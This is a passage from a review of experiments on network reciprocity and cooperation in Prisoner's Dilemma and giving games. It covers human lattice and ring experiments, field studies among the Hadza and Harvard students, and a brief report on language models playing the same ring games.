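The way the screen displayed payoffs weakens this result as evidence against the theory about hubs. Each student saw neighbours' payoffs rescaled to the student's own number of ties. If a neighbour with two ties earned 10, a student with five ties saw 25. This kept students from guessing how many ties others had, but it also meant a hub never looked successful merely because it had many ties. Szolnoki and colleagues' simulations had already shown that hubs lose their advantage when players compare average payoffs. An experiment that displayed total payoffs would test the hub mechanism more directly.

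### What the students responded to

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues explain the result by how the students made decisions. A student's own last move and the share of their neighbours who had cooperated predicted their next move, but the payoff differences they saw did not. The table gives the chance of cooperating in the next round, calculated from the straight lines that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted to the data.

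| Own last move | Network | If no neighbour cooperated | If all neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Lattice | 46% | 58% |
| Cooperated | With hubs | 48% | 60% |
| Defected | Lattice | 35% | 20% |
| Defected | With hubs | 31% | 28% |

Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if their neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected were, if anything, less likely to cooperate when their neighbours had cooperated, perhaps in order to exploit them. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation, where the "mood" is the player's own last move.

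These probabilities are enough to predict a level of cooperation without any information about the network. Suppose that a share x of students cooperate and that everybody sees the same share among their neighbours. On the lattice, the share in the next round is

x(0.457 + 0.122x) + (1 − x)(0.350 − 0.149x).

Starting from 60%, cooperation drops to 42% after one round and settles at 37%. The probabilities for the network with hubs give 45% after one round and 39% in the long run. Both results are close to the cooperation levels observed in the early rounds.

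They don't explain the slow decline to 30%, which requires the students themselves to change. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that the number of students who rarely cooperated grew throughout the experiment, and suggested that some conditional cooperators gave up and became defectors.

Hubs help cooperation in the scale-free simulations only because their neighbours copy successful players. If people don't respond to payoffs, a hub is to them like any other neighbour whose last move they can see. Clusters of cooperators also provide little protection. On the lattice, a student who had just cooperated and was surrounded by four cooperators still had a 42% chance of defecting next.

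Four of the same researchers had predicted this outcome in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012). They simulated a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators that was based on an earlier experiment. The level of cooperation was the same on very different networks as in a population where everyone interacted with everyone else.

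Conditional cooperation also appears in a separate experiment by Jordan, Rand and colleagues, *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013), which found that both cooperative and selfish behaviour spread between neighbours when ties were relatively fixed. Moody conditional cooperation describes people's behaviour, which different motives could produce. For example, *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the Aragón data with a model in which people weigh their own gain against doing what others do.

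### Did people copy successful neighbours?

The earlier experiment took place in Madrid and used a setup close to Nowak and May's original simulation. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, put 169 students on a 13-by-13 lattice with eight neighbours each and used the same payoffs of 7, 10 and 0, but in euro cents. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with neighbours who changed every round, and 58 with a new set of fixed neighbours.

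Cooperation started above 50% in the first part and fell to a fairly steady low level after about 25 rounds. It fluctuated around 20% in the second part, then began the third at 32% and soon fell again. When Grujić and colleagues simulated players who copied their highest-paid neighbour on the same lattice with the same payoffs, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%.

The students do not appear to have copied their best-paid neighbour. More than 70% of their moves matched that neighbour's last move, but with only two possible moves, many matches occur by chance. To estimate how many, Grujić and colleagues kept each student's sequence of moves and reassigned the students to random positions on the lattice, a thousand times. Matches were about as common in these rearrangements as in the experiment. No student reported copying the best-paid neighbour either.

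The students also behaved quite differently from one another. In the first part, 41 of the 169 always or mostly defected, three always or mostly cooperated, and 125 were conditional cooperators. By the third part, there were 69 defectors, nine cooperators and 91 conditional cooperators. A simulation with these proportions reproduced the level of cooperation and the spread of earnings, while one in which everybody followed the same average rule made earnings too equal.

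Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) did find what looked like imitation in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*. They placed people on 4-by-4 lattices. Fifteen groups played 25 rounds in fixed positions, while members of 10 other groups changed position every round. People in the fixed groups were more likely to change their move the further they were behind a neighbour who had made the other one. This relation resembled the S-shaped copying rule in Cardillo and colleagues' simulations.

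However, people also changed their moves when all their neighbours had made the same move as they had, leaving no different move to copy. Explaining these changes required adding a "mutation" rate of around 30% to imitation, compared with at most 1% in Holme and colleagues' reported runs. Such frequent changes break up clusters of cooperators from inside.

In *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014), Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues offer another explanation for the apparent imitation. A player's payoff gap depends on how many neighbours cooperated, so a response to the neighbours' moves can look like a response to their payoffs. When the researchers compared only players with the same number of cooperating neighbours, the payoff gap no longer mattered. Simulated moody conditional cooperators also produced the S-shaped curve, even though their rule ignores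 payoffs. Simulated imitators did not produce moody conditional cooperation.

*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) also analysed the decisions of all 400 players in the 4-by-4 experiment. A later review of the evidence for imitation describes this paper's support as borderline.

That review is part of *Do people imitate when making decisions?* by Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), who also tested the role of payoffs. They placed 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, in nine groups of 16 on 4-by-4 lattices for 50 rounds. Five groups saw their neighbours' moves and earnings, and four saw only the moves.

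Cooperation fell from about 50% to between 30% and 40% whether earnings were visible or hidden. But people who could see earnings reacted more strongly to them. In Grujić and Lenaerts's regression, a ten-point gap in earnings raised the odds of changing one's move by about 90% when earnings were visible and by about 30% when they were hidden. The gap still matters when hidden because it partly reflects the neighbours' moves, so the difference between the two figures better estimates the effect of seeing earnings.

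This is better evidence of imitation than the earlier experiments provide, but the very small p-values overstate its strength. The analysis treats every decision as a separate observation, even though people in a group influence one another and there were only nine groups. Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge that a neighbour's high earnings could also provoke resentment instead of imitation.

So we can't conclude that people ignore payoffs altogether, but paying attention to them did not help cooperation in this experiment. Defectors earned more than cooperators, so people who responded to success had more reason to defect, and cooperation was slightly lower where earnings were visible.

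### A ring where cooperation lasted

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that the earlier experiments had failed because most had not met the condition b/c > k. They therefore arranged people in a ring, each tied to the nearest one, two or three people on either side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour b points. After every round, people saw each neighbour's move and total payoff.

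Their first experiment used 109 people from Yale University's subject pool, in groups of about eight. Each group played 50 rounds on a ring, where everybody had two neighbours, and b/c was 6. In seven sessions people kept their places, and in the other six the program reshuffled the ring every round.

Cooperation showed no significant trend over the 50 rounds when neighbours were fixed, but declined when they changed. In the second half, cooperation was significantly higher on the fixed rings (p = 0.039). Unlike the students in Madrid and Aragón, these participants played only one version, so experience with one could not affect play in the other.

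For the second experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. They tested every combination of two, four or six neighbours with a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. Each combination had four sessions of about 24 people, who played 15 rounds without knowing in advance how many rounds there would be.

In three of the nine combinations, b/c was greater than k. In these three combined, cooperation fell at first and then held steady in the second half of the game. In the other six, it kept falling. Cooperation in the last round was significantly higher where b/c exceeded k than where the two were equal (p = 0.034), but it was not significantly lower where b/c was below k than where they were equal.

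Cooperators also clustered together only where b/c exceeded k. Rand and colleagues measured clustering as the average share of cooperators' neighbours who cooperated, minus the same share for defectors. This difference quickly became positive in the three favourable combinations, and was not significantly different from zero in the others. Clustering also removed most of the advantage of defecting. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators when b/c was at or below k, but not when it was above.

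People may have cooperated more in the favourable combinations simply because b/c was higher, which made cooperation worth more. The main results held after Rand and colleagues adjusted for b/c, although the difference in the last round was then only just significant (p = 0.047). They also ran the three favourable combinations with reshuffled neighbours, and cooperation declined in the second half even though b/c still exceeded k.

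These controls are fairly convincing evidence that fixed neighbours helped cooperation. The evidence that the threshold for b/c is exactly k is weaker. Two of the three favourable combinations had only two neighbours, so the evidence for larger neighbourhoods comes only from four sessions with four neighbours and a b/c of 6.

### Why both results can stand

The two sets of experiments tested different things, although the papers' titles seem to contradict each other. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that people cooperate no more on a network with hubs than on a lattice. Rand and colleagues found that people can cooperate more when their neighbours stay fixed than when they change. Everybody in a given ring in Rand and colleagues' experiments had the same number of neighbours, so those experiments provide no evidence about hubs.

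The studies also used different criteria for success. Cooperation on the rings was called "stable" if it stopped falling, even if many people still defected. Grujić and Lenaerts inferred a cooperation level of 45% to 60% from the results, which is far below what many simulations produce. In Aragón, cooperation kept falling slowly after the initial drop.

Most of the remaining difference could come from payoffs. Rand and colleagues compare games that have no exact b and c by using the ratio

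(R + T − P − S)/(T + P − R − S),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. In a donation game this equals b/c. The payoffs in Madrid and Aragón give 17/3, or 5.67.

The comparison is more informative if it also accounts for group size. The fifth column of the table below gives the threshold from the equal-degree formula introduced earlier, (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). The formula assumes weak selection and simple imitators, so the threshold shows only what the theory behind the rule would predict.

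| Experiment | People per network | Neighbours | Payoff ratio | Threshold | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Fell |
| Madrid lattice | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | Fell |
| Aragón lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.0 | Fell |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Fell |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | About 8 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | Held steady |
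| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Held steady |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Held steady |

(The last two rows share a result, because Rand and colleagues pooled the favourable combinations when they tested for a trend.)

Group size matters most for Grujić and Lenaerts's experiment. In a group of only 16, each person with four neighbours is tied to more than a quarter of the others, which raises the threshold to 7. The theory therefore predicts that cooperation should fail at the ratio of 5 they used, which they chose because it exceeded the number of neighbours. They concluded from the fall in cooperation that the rule may need revision, but this result is not evidence against the theory.

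Several other experiments also had b/c ratios that were too low. Rand and colleagues list a public goods game by Suri and Watts (2011), in which everybody had five neighbours, the effective b/c was 2.67, and none of the network structures tested promoted cooperation. Cassar (2007) compared local, small-world and random networks at a ratio of 4 with four neighbours each, and none of these promoted cooperation either. These studies show that rearranging ties does not promote cooperation when the ratio is too low, but they leave open whether clustering would help at a higher ratio.

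Comparing the lattices doesn't settle that question either. The clustering coefficient was 3/7 in the Madrid lattice and zero in the lattices with four neighbours, and cooperation declined on all these lattices. But the Madrid lattice also had twice as many neighbours per person and, by the formula, an unfavourable payoff ratio.

A high b/c makes the dilemma milder, as Grujić and colleagues pointed out in 2014. Defecting against a cooperator earns only 20% more than mutual cooperation at a b/c of 6, but twice as much as mutual cooperation at a b/c of 2. The successes on the rings therefore come from games in which people had less to gain from defecting, although the reshuffled groups show that a high b/c was not enough without fixed neighbours.

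Fixed neighbours alone did not sustain cooperation either. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, cooperation started at an average of 69.5% across all conditions. In groups whose ties stayed fixed, it was 42.8% after 15 rounds.

### Where the evidence still conflicts

The Aragón lattice is the only exception in the table, because cooperation fell by half even though the payoff ratio was well above the threshold. The network with hubs should also have favoured cooperation. Its average of 3.13 neighbours is well below 5.67, and Konno's formula, which allows for unequal degrees, gives it a threshold of about 4.6.

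Rand and colleagues object that the experiment had only one run on each network. This is a limitation, because the same chance events can affect everybody on a network. But a lattice of 625 people contains many neighbourhoods that are far apart, and cooperation declined on both networks, so chance seems unlikely to explain the decline.

They also suggest that high-school students experimented more with their moves than older participants would. The data support more frequent switching among the students. On the rings, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time when b/c exceeded k and 14.1% of the time when it did not. The fitted lines for the Aragón lattice give about 42% for the same rate. The automatic moves can't explain this, since the computer reversed a student's last move in only about 1% of all moves.

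Such switching raises the payoff ratio that cooperation needs. According to Rand and colleagues, a switching rate of 5.1% raises the ratio needed with four neighbours from 4 to 4.99. At 42%, the ratio needed could easily exceed 5.67. A version of the rule that includes random switching may therefore be consistent with the Aragón result.

This defence makes the rule less useful for prediction, because the switching rate has to be measured in the same experiment. It also doesn't explain why people switch. Rand and colleagues suggest that people experiment more when they correctly judge that cooperation has poor prospects, but cooperation had good prospects in Aragón by their own rule. Age, the payoffs and the rescaled display could all have contributed, but nobody has tested them separately.

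It is also unclear why cooperation lasted on the rings. Reshuffling breaks up clusters of cooperators, but it also stops people from rewarding or punishing the same neighbours later. The gain from fixed neighbours could therefore come from direct reciprocity rather than from the clustering described by the theory. In the Madrid experiment, cooperators responded positively to cooperating neighbours only when those neighbours were fixed, which Grujić and colleagues interpret as a sign of direct reciprocity.

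Rand and colleagues reply that repetition alone can't explain their results, because people also had fixed neighbours in the combinations where cooperation declined. But reciprocity should work better when cooperation is worth more and people have fewer neighbours to keep track of, the same conditions that make b/c exceed k. A useful test would hold b/c and k constant, keep neighbours fixed, and vary only how easily cooperators could form clusters.

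People might follow the rule for an even simpler reason. A single cooperating neighbour covers a cooperator's whole cost exactly when b/c is at least k. With two neighbours and a b/c of 6, a cooperator pays 20 points and gets 60 back from one cooperating neighbour. With six neighbours and a b/c of 2, a cooperator pays 60 points and needs three cooperating neighbours to recover them. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may keep cooperating as long as it doesn't leave them worse off than if everybody defected.

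This explanation fits the rings but fits the other experiments poorly. In Aragón, everybody earned zero if all defected, and a cooperator could never earn less than that, yet cooperation declined. In Grujić and Lenaerts's game, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earned 5 points, while everybody earned 4 if all defected, and cooperation declined there too.

The starting conditions may also matter. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review, lists the share and position of the first cooperators, low payoff ratios and conditional cooperation among the possible reasons why experiments and simulations disagree. Grujić and Lenaerts also cite a 2018 experiment by Li, Jusup and colleagues as confirming the b/c rule, so support for it comes from more than one research group.

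The most informative next experiment would use several large lattices where each person has four neighbours and the payoff ratio is well above 6. Some groups would keep the same neighbours, and others would have changing ones. If cooperation declined equally in both conditions, its success on the rings would probably depend on people having very few neighbours. A similar experiment on networks with hubs would need to show people total payoffs, since the scale-free predictions depend on them.

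### Language models on the same ring

In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024), Han, Battu and colleagues repeated Rand and colleagues' experiments using two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, instead of people. Much more capable models have since replaced both. The researchers told the models to pretend to be human players and ran each setting five times, with groups of eight or 25.

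GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of b/c and k, and its groups tended to alternate between higher and lower cooperation from round to round. GPT-4 cooperated more when its neighbours changed every round than when they were fixed, the reverse of what people did. On fixed rings it responded to the payoffs, cooperating most when it had two neighbours and b/c was greater than 2. Han and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were poor substitutes for human participants in network experiments.

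## Cooperation measured among people's own friends and camp-mates

Other researchers have mapped people's existing ties, rather than assigning neighbours by computer, and then measured how much those people give. These studies come closest to a direct test of network reciprocity, because neither the ties nor the behaviour comes from a model. But most observe people at only one point in time, and cooperators can be tied to one another for several reasons.

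### Honey in 17 Hadza camps

The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, live in camps of about 30 people, share food widely, and often change camp-mates. For *Social Networks and Cooperation in Hunter-Gatherers* (2012), Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues visited 17 camps in 2010 and studied 205 adults.

Researchers measured ties in two ways. For the "campmate network", people looked at posters with photographs of 517 Hadza adults and named up to ten others of the same sex they would like to live with next. For the "gift network", each person anonymously gave three sticks of honey to between one and three other adults in the camp. The campmate network had 1,263 ties and the gift network had 426. The limit of ten names mattered little for women, since only 3% reached it, but 21% of men did.

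Everybody also played a public goods game, which extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group. Each person received four sticks of honey and secretly chose how many to put in a common pool, keeping the rest. The researchers tripled the pool and divided it equally among the players in the camp. With 12 players, each stick contributed returned a quarter of a stick to everybody, so the contributor lost three-quarters of a stick and the other 11 together gained 2.75. On average, women contributed 2.32 sticks and men 2.22.

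Contributions differed more between camps, and less within them, than they did when the researchers randomly reassigned the same contributions among all the players. For each extra stick a person contributed, each of their friends contributed 0.13 sticks more in the campmate network and 0.21 more in the gift network, where friends of friends also contributed 0.15 more.

People who contributed more did not have more ties. This does not support the prediction from scale-free simulations that hubs are the most likely to cooperate, although a test for a simple trend could miss low cooperation among people with an intermediate number of ties. Both networks had far more triangles than random networks of the same size, but Apicella and colleagues did not test whether this clustering was related to how much people gave.

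### Giving and repayment at Harvard

The honey game measures giving to a whole camp, but Leider, Möbius and colleagues (2009), in *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*, measured giving to named individuals. They asked Harvard undergraduates to list ten friends and used the lists to find each student's friends, friends of friends and more distant acquaintances. The students then decided how much to give to people at each distance.

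In the first experiment, students divided 50 tokens between themselves and another student, who had no say in the split. In the version shown in the table, a token was worth 10 cents to the giver and 30 cents to the recipient. In the second experiment, students started with $45 and stated the most they would pay for the other student to receive $30.

For some choices, neither student learned which decision had determined their payment. For others, both did, and the recipient could return the favour later. The table gives the average choices.

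| Recipient | Tokens given, hidden | Tokens given, revealed | Most they would pay, hidden | Most they would pay, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 19.2 | 24.3 | $12.80 | $14.50 |
| Friend of a friend | 16.8 | 21.7 | $9.00 | $11.30 |
| Three steps away | 15.1 | 19.8 | $7.10 | $9.30 |
| Four steps away | 12.2 | 14.8 | $7.70 | $8.80 |

In the token game, Leider and colleagues estimated that friends received more than distant students even when choices were hidden. The difference was 52% of the average gift to an unnamed student. Revealing the choice added another 24 percentage points, so the prospect of future dealings explains about a third of the friends' total advantage (24 out of 76). In the second experiment, the figures were 88% and 35%, which gives a slightly smaller share.

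Revealing the choice did not increase the friends' advantage when a token was worth less to the recipient than to the giver. This supports repayment as the explanation, because two friends can both profit from exchanging favours only if the favours are worth more to the recipient than to the giver. Students who only wanted to look generous would have had reason to favour their friends whatever the tokens were worth to the recipient.

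When choices were revealed and tokens were worth more to the recipient, students also gave more to friends with whom they had more friends in common. The time friends spent together made no significant difference. Clustering was therefore associated with more giving, apparently because common friends make it riskier not to return a favour. In the simulations, triangles help cooperation in a different way.

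Generous students also had more generous friends. In the token game, friends of the most generous students gave 25% more to unnamed students than friends of the most selfish did. In the second experiment, friends of the most generous students would pay over $5 more to help them than friends of the most selfish would to help theirs. This difference disappeared once Leider and colleagues accounted for how generous the friends were to unnamed students, so the friends were not rewarding generosity.

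This resembles network reciprocity, but the theory also requires that others copy cooperators because the cooperators do well, and the experiments did not test that.

### Schoolgirls and the inverse distance rule

Giving fell more steeply with distance among younger people. *The 1/d Law of Giving* (Goeree, McConnell and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment at an all-girls school in Pasadena, California, which *Social Interactions and Giving* (McConnell, 2010) describes in detail. Girls throughout the school named up to five friends. Four months later, fifth- and sixth-graders divided $6 between themselves and each of ten named girls: three friends, three friends of friends and four girls further away in the network.

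The share they gave closely followed the formula

(1/6)(1 + 2/d),

where d is the number of steps between the two girls. This gives half the money to a friend, a third to a friend of a friend, and close to a sixth to somebody very distant. Characteristics such as shyness, height and popularity explained only 5% of the variation in giving. Adding distance and other network measures raised this to 29%, and distance accounted for most of the improvement. The number of girls who named somebody as a friend did not significantly predict how much that person gave, and neither did three measures of her position in the network.

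The design left little room for repayment. Recipients didn't learn who had given them what, and only one of each girl's ten decisions counted. Every girl both gave and received, and took her earnings home in a sealed envelope. Most of the decline with distance therefore probably reflects a preference for closer friends, although girls could still have told one another what they gave. The experiment had no version in which recipients learned who gave what, so it can't show how much expected repayment would have added.

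Having many ties would raise a girl's earnings without making her more generous. McConnell used the fitted model to simulate games throughout the school and found that the most popular girls would receive about three times as much as the least popular.

### Popularity and triangles in everyday help

Studies of everyday help also relate cooperation to the number and arrangement of ties. *Social Support and Network Formation in a Small-Scale Horticulturalist Population* maps who helps whom among all the adults in a farming population. People tended to help those who already had many helpers, and helping ties tended to form triangles. Both patterns predicted help much better than kinship or repayment did.

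Repayment matters more in other populations. *The dynamics of men's cooperation and social status in a small-scale society* (von Rueden, Redhead and colleagues, 2019) followed men's cooperation for eight years and found large effects of kinship, repayment and common partners. Men of higher status also gained more partners. In *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (Redhead, Gervais and colleagues, 2024), 496 people in four rural Colombian communities played games with others they knew. There were signs that their behaviour depended both on how people had treated each other and on how they had treated third parties. *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives* (Lange and Waring, 2025) also found widespread repayment among 1,528 members of 35 clubs that buy food in bulk.

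People with more ties may simply receive more help. *The narrow gap between norms and cooperative behaviour* (Thomas, Bårdsen and Næss, 2018) found that Saami reindeer herders in Norway who had larger cooperation networks received more in an economic game.

When helping defines a tie, as it does among the horticulturalists, these patterns can't show that popularity or triangles cause cooperation. A person whom many others help is then popular by definition. A better test would measure friendship and cooperation separately, as the Hadza and Harvard studies did.

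### Why cooperators are found together

Network reciprocity predicts that cooperators will have cooperative neighbours, but so do several other explanations. The table gives a way to test each one.

| Explanation | A test that could separate it from the others |
|---|---|
| People choose friends who give as much as they do | Measure giving first, then record who forms ties |
| Friends influence each other | Assign contacts at random, or follow people as their contacts change |
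| Friends share the same surroundings | Compare tied and untied people in the same place |
| Friends expect repayment | Hide the giver's choice from the recipient |
| People copy friends who do well (network reciprocity) | Raise the payoffs of randomly chosen cooperators and see whether their friends start to cooperate |

The first explanation looks weak for the Hadza. In *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change*, Smith, Larroucau and colleagues (2018) repeated the honey game in later years and collected data on 383 people in 56 camps between 2010 and 2016. Camp-mates gave similar amounts every year. But people who had given similar amounts in one year were no more likely to live together later, and there was little sign that individuals were consistently generous or selfish. The best predictor of a person's contribution was the average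 contribution of their current camp-mates.

The Hadza also seem to have little basis for choosing generous camp-mates. When Smith (2019), in *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation*, asked people to rank their camp-mates, they disagreed about who had good moral character. They had only a weak preference for living with people of good character and a stronger one for living with good hunters.

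*What Do We Expect from Our Friends?* (2009), a companion study by the same researchers, found that Harvard students could not tell which of their friends were especially generous to strangers. The students therefore probably did not choose friends for that generosity, although they could have chosen them for a trait correlated with it.

The Hadza results fit influence better than choice, but shared surroundings could also make camp-mates alike. A run of successful hunts or a quarrel might change how much everybody in a camp gives. Apicella and colleagues partly addressed this by adjusting for differences between camps, and people with similar contributions were still more likely to be tied in the campmate network. But friends in the same camp may share experiences that others there do not, such as hunting or gathering together.

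Even clear evidence of influence would not establish network reciprocity, because copying makes neighbours alike even when it ignores payoffs. In the derivation of the b/c > k rule, such copying makes the probability of cooperating 1/(k − 1) higher for cooperators' neighbours than for defectors' neighbours. Hadza adults named about 6.5 people each in the campmate network, which gives a difference of 0.18. The measured association was 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.21), so copying that ignores payoffs could explain all of it. This comparison is rough, because the formula assumes mutual ties and no triangles.

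Among the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, repayment and need seem to matter more. In *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (2016), Smith, Dyble and colleagues found more reciprocal sharing in camps with more stable membership. Stability would favour both repayment and network reciprocity, so this finding alone can't separate them. But in *A friend in need is a friend indeed* (2018), the same group found that transfers in an experiment depended on need and not on cooperators favouring one another. Cooperation can therefore be common even where cooperators don't seek each other out.

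### Why these data do not give a critical ratio

To estimate a critical ratio, researchers would need to observe the same kind of population at several values of b/c and find the point where cooperation starts to spread. The Hadza game always tripled the pool. In a camp of 12 players, the total benefit to others was about 3.7 times the contributor's net cost, but that benefit went to everyone else in the camp rather than only to the contributor's friends.

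The Harvard token game did vary the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c. When choices were hidden, friends received 19 tokens if a token was worth three times as much to the recipient as to the giver, 12 if it was worth the same, and 8 if it was worth a third as much. In the last case, two friends who gave each other tokens would both end up with less money, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Students still gave tokens in that case, so the amount given to friends doesn't show whether b/c is above a threshold.

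The level of cooperation also depends on the game. Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* describes a later Hadza experiment in which people could give tokens to a camp-mate or take tokens away. Of those who started with more than their camp-mate, only 41% gave any away, and 30% took more. An estimate based on the honey game might therefore not apply to other kinds of sharing.

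The Hadza data do allow a simpler calculation. Suppose friends play a donation game, and a person who cooperates one unit more has friends who each cooperate 0.21 units more, as in the gift network. More cooperative people then get higher payoffs if 0.21b is greater than c, so b/c must be above about 4.8 (confidence interval about 3 to 10). For the campmate network, the threshold is 7.7 (about 5 to 20).

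These are break-even points for earnings, not critical ratios. They would be the same whether friends were alike because of choice, influence or shared surroundings. A critical ratio also depends on whom people copy, and on how well cooperators do compared with their rivals for influence.

Harrison, Sciberras and James (2011), in *Strength of Social Tie Predicts Cooperative Investment in a Human Social Network*, asked members of a real social group to endure physical discomfort to earn money for one another. They endured more for people they had stronger ties with. This is a convincing measure of willingness to bear a cost, but discomfort and money are in different units, so dividing one by the other does not give a b/c to compare with a threshold.

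To estimate a critical ratio, researchers could map friendships in many villages or schools and have people play repeatedly with their own friends. They would randomly assign each community a different b/c and track whether cooperation rose or fell. They would also need to record whose behaviour people copied, and whether they copied friends who earned more. They could use Allen and colleagues' method to predict each community's critical ratio in advance.
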